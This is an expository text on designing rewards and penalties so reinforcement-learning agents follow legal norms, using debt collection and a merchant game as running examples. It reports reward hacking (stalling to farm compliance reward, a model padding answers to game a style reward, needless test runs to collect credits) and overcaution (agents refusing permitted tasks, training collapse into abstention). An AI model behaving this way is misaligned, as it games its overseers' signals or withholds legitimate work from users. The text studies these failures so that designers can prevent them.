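The same is true of any rule with this form. In their 2024 paper, Neufeld and colleagues prove that as long as the condition of such a rule stays false, its automaton remains in an accepting state, which triggers the reward. For example, as long as a consumer has disputed nothing, the debt collector continuously complies with its duty to suspend collection after a written dispute.

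The unearned reward also grows with the number of rules. If the designer gives +1 per step for complying with each of twenty conditional norms, an agent collects 20 per step even when none of them applies. Over an endless episode with γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 200.

### The original restraining bolt

The original restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues pays for compliance in this way. Each formula φᵢ has its own reward rᵢ, and at every step the agent receives

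task reward + Σ rᵢ, summed over all formulas φᵢ that its history so far satisfies

The authority that writes the formulas needs to know only roughly how large the task rewards are, so that it can scale its own.

The bolt worked well in the simulated tasks that its inventors chose. In the video game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the formula required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. An agent that could only move its paddle and one that could also shoot both learned to follow this order with the same bolt. In another task, a robot had to visit coloured cells on a 35-cell grid in a set sequence.

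Each of these formulas describes a task and is false until the agent completes it. The training system also ended each episode as soon as the formula became true or could no longer become true, or when the agent ran out of actions. The agent could not gain by stalling, because it received no rewards after the first success.

A conditional norm usually holds from the first step, so if the training system ended the episode as soon as the formula was true, the episode would end before the agent had done anything. If the system let the episode continue, the agent would keep receiving reward for the bolt.

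### The merchant and the bandits

Neufeld and colleagues found that agents trained with compliance rewards got stuck in cycles to prolong their episodes. To explain why, they work through a small example from a simulated game, in which a merchant collects goods and carries them to a market. The merchant starts among bandits. It can fight its way out, or it can try to escape, which in this version always fails. Further on are a rock with ore and a tree with wood. Extracting either resource earns 50 and each item delivered to the market earns 100. The norm forbids extracting wood:

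□( at tree → ¬extract )

The bolt gives a reward of r for each step on which the merchant does not violate this norm. The example compares three policies, counting steps from the encounter with the bandits.

- **Obey (π₁).** The merchant fights, extracts only the ore and sells it. Its value is V₁ = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- **Take the wood (π₂).** The merchant extracts and sells both resources, and loses r on the step where it takes the wood. Its value is V₂ = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
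- **Stay with the bandits (π₃).** The merchant makes 15 useless attempts to escape, after which its injuries end the episode with a penalty of 50. Its value is V₃ = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

Obeying must beat taking the wood. Most terms cancel in V₁ > V₂, which leaves

r > 50 + 100γ⁶

Obeying must also beat staying with the bandits. From V₁ > V₃ it follows that

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

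With γ = 0.9, r must be above 103.14 to deter the violation and below 59.99 to prevent stalling. No number is both. The values of the three policies at different rewards show how the agent goes from one fault to the other:

| r | Obey | Take the wood | Stay with the bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401 | **436** | 387 |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | **625** |
| 110 | 792 | 787 | **863** |

At r = 110, the reward is finally large enough to make obeying better than taking the wood, but by then staying with the bandits is better than either.

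The calculation assumes that the merchant loses only one reward per violation. Strictly, a formula that begins with "at every step" stays false once the merchant has broken it, so the original bolt would give no reward for the rest of the episode. Taking the wood would then forfeit r on each of steps 4 to 9, and a reward above about 22 would deter it. A reward of 40 would seem to meet both conditions.

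But a merchant with r = 40 can do better than any of the three policies by making some useless escape attempts, then fighting, collecting the ore and going to market. Each step of delay brings another r and reduces the value of everything afterwards by a tenth. Delay is therefore worthwhile if r is more than a tenth of V₁, which is true for every r above about 21.6. The reward would have to be above 22.0 to protect the tree and below 21.6 to prevent delay, so again no number works. These limits are so close that slightly different task rewards would have left a usable range. A suitable compliance reward may therefore not exist, and a designer would have to do this arithmetic for each task.

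The problem can also arise outside small games with a table of values. In a 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues argue that a recent method for training neural networks to satisfy temporal formulas is open to the same procrastination because it also rewards compliance. They infer this from the method's design and did not test it.

### Paying less often

An obvious remedy is to reward compliance only when the norm's condition holds. The merchant would then get r for passing the tree without extracting wood, but nothing for stalling with the bandits. By the formulas above, any r over 103.14 would deter the violation.

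This works because the merchant passes a single tree and cannot turn back. If it could wait beside the tree, a reward of 110 for leaving the wood alone would be worth 1,100 over an endless episode, and the merchant would stall there. A car rewarded for stopping when pedestrians are present might learn to seek out busy crossings. A debt collector rewarded for suspending collection after a dispute gains by provoking disputes, for instance by misstating the amount owed. In each case, the reward makes the situation that triggers it valuable to the agent, even where the law is meant to discourage that situation.

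The designer could also reward the agent only once, when it fulfils a norm. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) tested this with a simulated robot that had to pick up a battery in a shop, pay for it at the cash register and, in a later test, leave through the door. The system classes each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral, so the robot gets no reward for a duty it has not yet carried out. It gets a share of the reward when a norm changes to fulfilled, and a further reward when it has fulfilled them all, which also ends the episode.

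Tomic and colleagues point out that the separate rewards could still mislead the robot, because it might break one rule about the order of events and still collect the reward for the next. They therefore cancelled all later rewards after a violation. The robot then made steady progress in a shop with 13 items, although 4 million training steps were not always enough.

All the norms in those tests required the robot to do something, or to do things in a certain order. Rewarding an agent just once for obeying a prohibition is harder, because there is no moment when it has finished complying with a ban on, say, calling at night. The designer could reward the agent at the end of the episode if it never broke the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues provide for this with a label, *Done*, which becomes true when an episode ends.

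Rewarding the merchant at the end would stop it from stalling, since delay would only postpone the reward. A reward above about 194 for reaching the market would also deter it from taking the wood. However, the merchant would lose the whole reward at its first violation, so the reward would not discourage a second. An agent also learns slowly from a single reward at the end, because it can't tell which earlier actions mattered. When Tomic and colleagues rewarded their robot only for fulfilling every norm, it learned the task in a shop with three items. With 13 items, it failed in almost all of its ten trials unless the researchers simplified what it observed.

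### Charging for time

A designer who keeps the rewards for lawful conduct could also subtract a penalty c at every step. The merchant needs the same number of steps whether or not it takes the wood, so the penalty does not affect that choice, and r must still exceed 103.14. The condition that keeps the merchant from staying with the bandits now applies to r − c instead of r. Both conditions hold with r = 110 and c = 60. To stop the merchant from delaying and then finishing, r − c must be below 21.6, so with r = 110 the penalty would have to rise to about 90.

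As the cost c approaches r, the net reward for compliance shrinks to zero. At c = 110, a lawful step brings 0 and a violation brings −110, which is a violation penalty. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, uses such penalties from the start, which removes the incentive to prolong episodes.

If the penalty is higher still, the agent may lose reward at every step and try to end the episode as quickly as possible. Jena and colleagues tested rewards that were always negative in a game where the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one. Opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still shut. In games with such shortcuts, the agents settled on inferior policies. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns of the same effect wherever an episode can end in several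 ways. A debt-collection agent trained with such penalties might write off a debt as uncollectable just to close the file.

A step penalty can be much smaller if it doesn't have to offset a steady reward. Tomic and colleagues penalized their robot by 0.0001 per step, or at most 0.2 over a full episode of 2,000 steps, while the reward for fulfilling every norm was almost 2.

### Changing the discount factor

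Lowering γ makes the later rewards from stalling less valuable. In the merchant example with γ = 0.8, r must be above 76.2 to deter the violation, below 123.3 to stop the merchant from staying with the bandits, and below 79.6 to stop the merchant from delaying and then finishing. A reward of 78 meets all three conditions.

The same change makes the task itself less valuable to the agent. A sale worth 100 ten steps from now counts for less than 11 when γ = 0.8, about a third of its value at γ = 0.9. Neufeld and colleagues object that the designer may already have tuned γ to help the agent learn its main task, and may not be free to change it. This objection is much stronger for long tasks. If settling a debt takes 100 steps and earns 1,000, the settlement's present value at γ = 0.8 is less than 0.000001, so the agent would have almost no reason to pursue it.

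### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to add rewards without creating any incentive to ride in circles or stall. Their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, concerns reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to help an agent learn faster. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to its goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

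F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the agent gains potential when it approaches the goal and loses the same amount when it moves away, so a full circle earns no extra reward. With discounting, the first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do all the later pairs. If the final state has potential 0, the extra rewards over the whole episode add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the ranking of all the other policies stays the same too.

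This guarantee makes the method useless for forbidding anything that the task rewards. Suppose a designer builds a legal reward from a potential of 20 while the agent's record is clean and 0 after any violation. An agent that breaks the law at once gets −20. With γ = 0.9, an agent that keeps a clean record gets 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 at every step, and the discounted sum over an endless episode is also −20. An agent that breaks the law on the third step gets −2 − 1.8 − 16.2 = −20. A larger potential would change all three totals by the same amount. In the merchant example, taking the wood is worth about 68 more than leaving it when there is no legal reward, and no choice of potential can change that difference.

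Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of reward that depends on the agent's transitions, apart from a simple rescaling of the original reward, can change which policy is best in some environments. A legal reward is supposed to change the best policy whenever breaking the law is profitable, so it cannot guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The designer must therefore check separately whether it causes stalling.

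Potential-based shaping can still affect how quickly an agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that it affects learning in the same way as changing the agent's initial estimates of how valuable its actions are. A potential that is higher for clean records would make the agent try lawful actions earlier, but with enough experience the agent would still learn that taking the wood earns more reward. If another part of the reward already makes obedience the best policy, the same potential could help the agent find that policy sooner.

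## Why penalising violations alone leads to inaction

Penalising violations without rewarding lawful conduct removes the incentive to stall. But a debt-collection agent that never phones anyone then gets a perfect legal score, unless the law requires it to act. Li and Shi call it the "inaction trap" when an agent avoids all penalties by doing nothing useful.

When violations are penalised, only the task reward gives the agent a reason to act. Whether that reward is enough depends on how sure the agent can be that an act is lawful.

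### When an agent unsure of the law will act

Suppose an act brings a task gain a, whether or not it is lawful, and costs a penalty k if it is illegal. The agent can't tell which it is, but the act is illegal with probability p. Acting is then worth a − pk on average and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent acts only if

p < a/k

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10, the agent acts only if the chance of illegality is below 10%.

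A reinforcement learner doesn't need an explicit estimate of p to behave this way. If it can't tell some lawful situations from unlawful ones, training averages the penalties over all of them. Suppose the collector works from California and phones people with California area codes at 6:30 p.m., but 12% of them have moved to New York, where it is 9:30 p.m. The legality check uses their addresses, which the agent can't see. Each call is worth 1 − 0.12 × 10 = −0.2 on average, so the agent learns to make no evening calls, even though 88% of them would have been lawful.

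The ratio a/k therefore determines how many lawful calls the agent will forgo to prevent one illegal call. At a limit of 10%, it will forgo up to nine. If a designer raises the penalty to 100 as a precaution, the limit falls to 1% and the agent will forgo up to 99.

The risk of a violation that the agent will accept also rises with the gain. If a large debt makes a call worth 5, the agent will make it at any risk below 50%. An agent with a fixed penalty therefore learns to make riskier calls to people who owe more, although nothing in Regulation F allows this.

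A designer can make the agent bolder by charging a cost c for leaving the task undone. Doing nothing is then worth −c, and the agent acts if

p < (a + c)/k

| Task gain a | Penalty k | Cost of inaction c | Agent acts if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 100% |

The last row shows that c can be too high. Once it reaches k − a, inaction earns no more reward than an action that is certain to break the law, so the agent has no reason to obey. The timing of the penalty for inaction also matters. An hourly penalty for silence also applies at night, when the law requires silence. A single penalty, applied if the file closes with the debt unpaid, lets the agent wait until morning without losing reward.

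With c = 1, the collector resumes its evening calls, including the 12% that are illegal. It would do better to find out where people live. Suppose it can look up an address or ask a lawyer, at a cost m, and then call only when doing so is lawful. This is worth (1 − p)a − m. With m = 0.2, checking first is better than calling without checking whenever p is above about 2%, and better than not calling whenever p is below 80%. In the example, checking is worth 0.68 per consumer, compared with −0.2 for calling everyone and 0 for calling nobody. No setting of k or c does as well, because neither gives the agent information about which calls are lawful.

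Economists have studied the same problem in firms that don't know exactly where the law draws the line. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, model a firm that chooses how far to push some harmful activity, such as the number of emails a collector sends. Let x be that number, L(x) the harm it causes and F(x) the chance that a court will find it unlawful. A firm that loses in court pays for the full harm. At the level x\* that is best for society, the firm's incentive to send one more email is

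[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability rise. The first term is positive and pushes the firm to send too many emails, because it may escape liability. The second is negative and pushes it to send too few, because each email it drops makes it less likely to pay anything at all. Uncertainty can therefore make people either too bold or too cautious.

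The pressure towards caution depends on the penalty for a slight violation. If a liable firm pays only for the harm beyond the lawful amount, a slight violation costs it almost nothing, the second term disappears, and the firm is never too cautious, though it may not be cautious enough. Most legal rewards for agents instead apply the same penalty however large the violation, so one email over the limit is penalised as heavily as fifty. Where the legal boundary is unclear, a penalty that starts small and grows with the excess should produce fewer needless refusals but more small violations. Calfee and Craswell's result is purely mathematical and assumes a firm that cares only about expected profit, an assumption that fits a trained agent better than it fits most firms.

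### Needless refusal in practice

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tests the threshold on language models, with wrong answers in place of illegal acts. The model receives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. It should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% for λ = 10. This limit is slightly stricter than the earlier one because a wrong answer also forfeits the gain.

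On a set of competition mathematics problems, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% but increased refusals from almost none to 34%. Correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%, so the model lost roughly three correct answers for each error it avoided. That is worthwhile at a penalty of 10, but not for a user who minds an error only twice as much as a missing answer.

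*TIAR* (2026) notes that with λ = 1, the break-even point is 50% however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on the model's other attempts at the same question: +1 if they all failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all succeeded. The break-even point stays at 50%, but refusing an easy question is now penalised more. Similarly, a designer could penalise the collector for inaction only on files where its other attempts collected the money lawfully, so that the penalty falls mostly on needless refusals.

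Refusals are hard to count in agents, because an agent that fails a task may have been unable to do it. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing agents on several versions of the same task in a simulated environment with software tools. One version looks risky but is authorised, and another looks routine but requires an unauthorised action. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine but were forbidden, and completed only 28.7% of those that looked risky but were permitted.

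Two comparisons suggest that much of this caution was needless. Kimi K3 was just as safe on the forbidden tasks and completed 58.7% of the permitted ones. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks, against 37.1% for the standard version, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the standard version's failures. The uncensored version was also much less safe, at 66.4% against 97.4%. We can't tell from these tests how each company trained its model, so we can't conclude that penalties caused the refusals.

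Yang and colleagues also trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has found out about permissions. Across ten systems, it raised average completion of the permitted tasks by 18.2 percentage points and average safety on the forbidden ones by 5.4 points. As with the collector's address lookup, better use of information reduced both errors at once, which changing the penalty cannot do.

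### How group-relative training gets stuck

The threshold applies to an agent that has already learned the value of its actions. An agent still in training can become far more cautious than the threshold requires because of how developers now train many language models.

In group-relative training, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training system compares the attempts with one another. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

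Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then raises the probability of choices made in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for choices made in attempts with a negative advantage. The method takes little compute because it doesn't need a separate estimate of how valuable each situation is.

The method is limited because it learns only from differences in reward between attempts. If the collector works on one file four times and never settles the debt, every attempt earns 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. It would also learn nothing from four successes with equal rewards.

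Now suppose the designer uses only violation penalties. In the four attempts, the agent makes two illegal calls in the first, one in each of the next two, and no calls at all in the last. The rewards are −2, −1, −1 and 0, and the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, so training reinforces the attempt in which the agent did nothing. After enough rounds, the agent does nothing in every attempt and all the rewards are 0. Learning then stops, even if the agent has never tried a lawful call that would have settled the debt.

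Adding a task reward helps only if the agent sometimes earns it. If one attempt in a hundred settles the debt, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include a settlement. In the rest, the agent learns from the penalties alone.

### Li and Shi's remedy

Li and Shi's method, RLVP, combines the rule engine's penalties with a reward for the outcome, and adds a credit for each action that fulfils a rule. It scales the penalties and credits separately from the outcome reward, and applies each one only to the words the model used to choose the relevant action. A lawful action therefore doesn't lose reward because of an illegal one elsewhere in the same episode. In one of their tests, on a chain of file-handling steps, the agent needed twice as many episodes when the penalties and credits were added into a single total score.

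The extra signal also lets the model learn when every attempt fails. In averages over three runs on the same kind of task, training on the outcome alone produced no usable signal in 65% of rounds. A common alternative, which discards uninformative groups and generates new ones, reduced that share only to 54% and needed 5.6 times as many episodes. With Li and Shi's signals, the share fell to 8%.

They give four rules for using penalties:

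1. Penalise only conduct that a program can verify and that the outcome reward does not already cover, such as calling outside business hours.
2. Use the penalty alongside the outcome reward and never in place of it. The outcome reward gives the agent a reason to act, and the penalty steers how it acts.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the corresponding compliant action, so that the agent has something to move towards as well as something to avoid.
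4. Make sure the agent can actually find the compliant action, if necessary by showing it a few scripted examples, and tie penalties and credits to concrete actions that it can't fake.

The third rule brings back compliance rewards and the dangers described in the last section. Li and Shi's credit is safer than a reward for every lawful step because it goes only to specific useful actions, but an agent can still collect it too often. In one software repair experiment, a model that could fix almost no bugs learned to run tests 7.6 times per episode in one run and 12.9 times in another, but still fixed essentially nothing. Li and Shi describe this as better engineering discipline, and admit that part of the increase follows directly from the credit. The extra testing also looks a lot like the needless calls of a debt collector paid per call. Elsewhere, they found that keeping the signals on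 for too long led to bloated episodes, and they recommend phasing them out once the agent complies reliably.

### How well the remedy works

Li and Shi tested whether penalties alone lead to inaction using theorem proving, where a computer checks each step of a proof. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with five training signals, running each three times. When the only signal was a penalty for steps that produced errors, the success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the model could most reliably avoid errors by attempting nothing. The three signals without penalties worked in every run. The signal that combined a penalty with a credit failed in two runs and reached a 100% success rate in the third.

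That last result should make us less confident in the third rule, though the penalty in this test was a poor one. It punished failed steps, which are a normal part of finding a proof, unlike calling at midnight to collect a debt. The result also rests on only three runs. In another experiment, Li and Shi found that a 2.4-fold speed-up from a single run became a slowdown when they repeated the run with identical settings, so they compared speeds over five runs per method.

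Li and Shi's strongest evidence for fewer violations comes from TerminalBench, a set of simulated system-administration tasks. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while task success stayed about the same. But success was close to zero to begin with, so it could hardly have fallen even if the agent had reduced violations merely by doing less. The experiment therefore can't rule out a mild form of the inaction trap. Li and Shi acknowledge that a more capable model still needs to be tested.

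Badly chosen rules can also lead to inaction. In customer-service tasks for a simulated airline, an agent trained with generic rules, such as "confirm before calling" a software tool, stopped making the risky calls altogether within a handful of training rounds. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect. Even so, an agent trained on the outcome alone did slightly better on average than the agents trained with these rules. The policy rules specified which changes were allowed, but not which allowed change the customer wanted.

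In another test, the agent never found the lawful route by itself. To write to a protected file, it first had to read an access list and request permission; otherwise the write silently failed. The untrained model never read the list, even when its instructions included the rule. Every method that relied only on rewards failed completely, since a reward can't reinforce an action the agent never takes. With a single demonstration, the trained agent succeeded on every new example. The same problem could arise for a phone agent that must pass a bank's authentication before discussing an account. If it has only ever tried skipping authentication or hanging up, penalising it for skipping teaches it to hang up.

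False alarms make inaction even more attractive. Li and Shi compared a fixed rule for detecting violations with a self-check, in which the model judged its own conduct, in a simulated consumer-service task. The self-check caught every violation, but about 6% of its flags were wrong. Agents trained with it never completed the task, and their violations hardly fell. Agents trained with the fixed rule had an average success rate of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs. Li and Shi call the rule decisive in every run, but these figures suggest that one run succeeded and two failed.

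### When training overshoots the threshold

A model can also stop acting when the lawful and useful action is one it already performs well. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show this for the scheme of +1, 0 and −λ. Let s be the probability that the model answers a question, and q its chance of being right. Answering is worth (1 + λ)q − λ on average. The strength of the training signal on the decision to answer is proportional to

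s(1 − s) × [(1 + λ)q − λ]

The factor s(1 − s) is largest when the model answers half the time and close to zero when it almost never answers, so a model that has stopped answering gets almost no signal to start again, however good its answers would be.

Developers usually add a KL penalty to the training objective, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. This penalty cannot be relied on to prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues prove that its pull on the decision to answer contains the same factor s(1 − s) as the reward signal, so the two fade together.

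The collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose reward on average, refusing must be an action the model can choose during training, and the model must use shared parameters to decide whether to answer different questions. Because the parameters are shared, penalties on hard questions lower the model's general tendency to answer, so it starts refusing easy questions too. A phone agent could easily meet all three conditions early in training, when most of its calls break some rule.

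Che and colleagues tested the prediction on a small language model answering trivia questions. They picked 500 questions that the model answered correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer these questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a larger model, the probability fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

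A designer looking at the reward might not notice this inaction, because the average reward rises from a negative number towards 0 as the model stops answering, which looks like improvement. In the debt collector's case, recorded violations would fall week by week. The designer also needs to track lawful calls and settled debts.

Mohamadi and colleagues saw something similar on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, their model refused 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but only about 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up refusing everything, for a reward of 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.559 per puzzle under the penalty of 20, so training had failed to find a better policy than refusing everything.

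Group-relative training adds another problem, because a very large penalty can stop almost all answers at first and then lose its effect on the few that remain. Once answers are so rare that a group of G attempts contains at most one, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. The lone answer gets an advantage of +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 2 or 2,000. The model then learns as though the penalty were 1, so its break-even point is 50%. With λ = 4.5, the intended break-even point is 82%, so training pushes the model to answer questions it should leave unanswered, such as those on which it is 60% sure.

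Che and colleagues propose fixing this by removing refusal from training. The model must always answer and also report its confidence, which the training system scores against the truth. The designer sets a confidence threshold only after training, and the model stays silent below it. In the small model, this raised both the share of questions it answered after training and its accuracy.

To apply this to law, the designer would have the agent always act during simulation and forecast whether each act was legal, then apply the limit a/k at deployment. An agent scored only on its forecasts could do well by breaking the law on purpose and correctly predicting the violation, so the reward for lawful success must outweigh the reward for accurate forecasts. The agent also has to commit violations to learn from them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on calls to real consumers.

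### A legal model that stopped answering

Rewards, like penalties, can produce a model that does nothing useful. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for sounding like a lawyer. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the model's answer was right, wrong or missing.

On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9% after training. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, with missing answers counted as wrong. The average response grew from 107 words to 193. The trained model's answers were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but it gave only about 35 answers, too few to show that training had preserved its legal reasoning.

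Sahoo and Shenk's proof does not fully support their claim that refusing to commit is the best response to any such reward. If a model can write the same essay with or without an answer at the end, both versions earn the same reward, so it has no reason to drop the answer. In terms of the threshold, a and k are both zero, and anything that slightly lowers the reward for answering will make dropping the answer the better choice.

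The length limit probably cut off many of the model's answers. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and was instructed to put its answer last, but the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that answers may have been cut off, and say they would have to test the trained model with a higher limit to find out. They trained the model only once.

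Their suggestions include asking for the answer first, ending the reward for length before the limit, and penalising the model for giving no answer (the penalty is c in the threshold). They also suggest rewarding correct answers, but a small reward would not be enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 for style, while responses late in training averaged about +1.0, so a short correct answer would need a bonus of more than 2 to score as well as a long essay that never answers the question.

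## Duties to act, exceptions, deadlines and duties after a breach

Doing nothing avoids every legal penalty only if the rules forbid conduct and never require it. Much of the law works this way. At common law, a stranger who watches someone drown in shallow water without trying to help generally commits no crime, though statutes in many countries require people to help. Where no such statute applies, failing to act is an offence only for someone who had a specific duty to act, which can come from another statute, a contract, a relationship such as parenthood, or a decision to take on someone's care.

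A duty to act can also come from a danger that the person created. In the English case *R v Miller* (1982), a squatter accidentally set fire to his mattress, noticed, and went to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had a duty to do something about the fire once he noticed it, even though he had started it by accident.

### Penalising omissions

These duties seem to conflict with Li and Shi's first rule for penalties, "penalize commission, never omission". But they are warning against penalties for lack of progress, such as a deduction for every unproductive step, which lead to the inaction trap.

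That reasoning doesn't apply to a duty with a trigger and a deadline. Once the debt collector has told a consumer about the debt, doing nothing for five days brings the penalty. A missing notice is as easy to check for as a late call, because the program needs only a clock and records of the first communication and the notice. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), which concerns agents that infer a group's norms by observation, defines every obligation by a condition that triggers it, a condition that discharges it, and the time allowed. A duty to "make progress on the file" has no clear discharge condition, so Li and Shi's warning applies fully to it.

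Their own rule engine already tracks pending obligations, but it gives the agent a credit for fulfilling one, which encourages it to incur obligations. Penalizing missed deadlines instead encourages the agent to avoid obligations, which can cause trouble early in training. Suppose a first conversation earns 5, a missed notice incurs a penalty of 20, and the untrained agent sends the notice on time in only one case out of ten. The expected reward for a conversation is then 5 − 0.9 × 20 = −13, and the agent may stop talking to consumers before it learns that sending the notice prevents the penalty. Showing it a few scripted examples of sending the notice, as Li and Shi recommend for lawful actions that an agent rarely tries, should help here too.

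### Obligation as violation plus sanction

In 1958 the philosopher Alan Ross Anderson proposed a definition of obligation that does without the word "ought". An act p is obligatory if failing to do it necessarily brings a sanction:

O(p) = necessarily( ¬p → sanction )

Stig Kanger circulated a similar idea in a 1950 typescript, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. The definition suits a reinforcement learner, which has no concept of duty but responds to penalties.

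The normative restraining bolt of Neufeld and colleagues applies it almost literally. For each norm i, the designer writes a formula ψᵢ that describes a violation and attaches a penalty rᵢ. At each step the agent receives

task reward − Σ rᵢ, summed over all norms i that it violates at that step

The agent receives no reward for complying, because rewards for compliance had led the merchant to stall. Each norm also has its own penalty. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) reports that early logics of this kind, by contrast, did not tie a violation to the norm that had been broken. Numbering the violations by norm was enough to resolve some of the paradoxes in these logics.

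The bolt covers three kinds of duty. Here β is the trigger, α is what the norm requires, and δ is the deadline.

| Duty | How the agent breaks it | Violation formula |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: α whenever β | β is true and α is false | ◇( β ∧ ¬α ) |
| Maintenance: after β, keep α true until δ | α becomes false before δ arrives | ◇( β ∧ ( ¬δ U ¬α ) ) |
| Achievement: after β, make α true before δ | δ arrives before α | ◇( β ∧ ( ¬α U δ ) ) |

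The designer gets each violation formula by negating the one for compliance. For example, "at every step, if β then α" becomes "at some step, β without α". Debt collection law has all three kinds of duty. The ban on calls after 9 p.m. is an immediate duty. After a written dispute, the collector has a maintenance duty not to collect until it has sent verification. Sending the notice is an achievement duty.

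Under the formulas, an agent is too late if it does what an achievement duty requires on the step at which the deadline δ becomes true. So if a notice may go out at any time on the fifth day, δ must be the midnight that ends that day.

A training episode may also end before the deadline, in which case no violation has occurred and the agent receives no penalty. A debt-collection agent that could end the episode by closing the file on day four would learn to close files instead of sending letters. To prevent this, the training system has to keep tracking the deadline after the file closes.

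### Penalising repeated breaches

After each breach, the bolt returns the automaton to its previous state if the duty is a maintenance duty, or to its starting state if it is an immediate or achievement duty.

Under the dispute rule, each demand for payment therefore brings another penalty until the collector sends verification. If the automaton returned to its start state instead, further demands would bring no penalty until there was a new dispute.

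Returning to the start after a missed deadline ends the duty, so the agent receives one penalty and then has no reason to perform the duty late. Late performance is often much better than none, so the designer may have to add a second duty that begins when the agent breaches the first.

### Duties that arise from a breach

A duty that arises because another duty has been broken is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld and colleagues tested one in their merchant game. Without norms, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits it met on the way. A "pacifist" set of norms told it to stay out of dangerous areas and, if bandits attacked it in one, to give up its goods instead of fighting:

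- ◇( at danger ), with a penalty of 5;
- ◇( at danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload ), with a penalty of 120.

The researchers forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so it could not avoid the first dangerous area. After 5,000 training episodes, it entered that area and unloaded its goods when the bandits attacked. When it could later choose its route, it avoided a second dangerous area, even though going through it offered more resources. Without the resets, it would have ignored the primary duty at that point, because after the first violation it would have received the same penalty whichever way it went.

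A penalty of 5 is small compared with the 100 that each item earns at the market. It was enough partly because a merchant that enters a dangerous area must also either lose its goods or fight, which reduces its reward by 120. The secondary duty therefore helps to deter breaches of the primary one.

Combining the two norms in one formula would lose the secondary duty. The combined formula for compliance is

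□( ¬at danger ) ∧ □( ( at danger ∧ attack ) → unload )

A merchant that never enters a dangerous area satisfies the second half automatically, so the whole formula is logically equivalent to the first half. Once the merchant has entered, the whole formula is false whatever it does about the bandits. A single penalty of 125 for breaking the combined rule would give it no legal reason to unload:

| Conduct | One combined rule | Separate rules |
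|---|---|---|
| Avoids the dangerous area | 0 | 0 |
| Enters and unloads | −125 | −5 |
| Enters and fights | −125 | −125 |

Philosophers have worked on a version of this problem since 1963, when Roderick Chisholm described a man called Jones who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. Jones doesn't go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that when these four statements are translated into many deontic logics, they either lead to a contradiction or lose a property they should have, such as being independent of one another.

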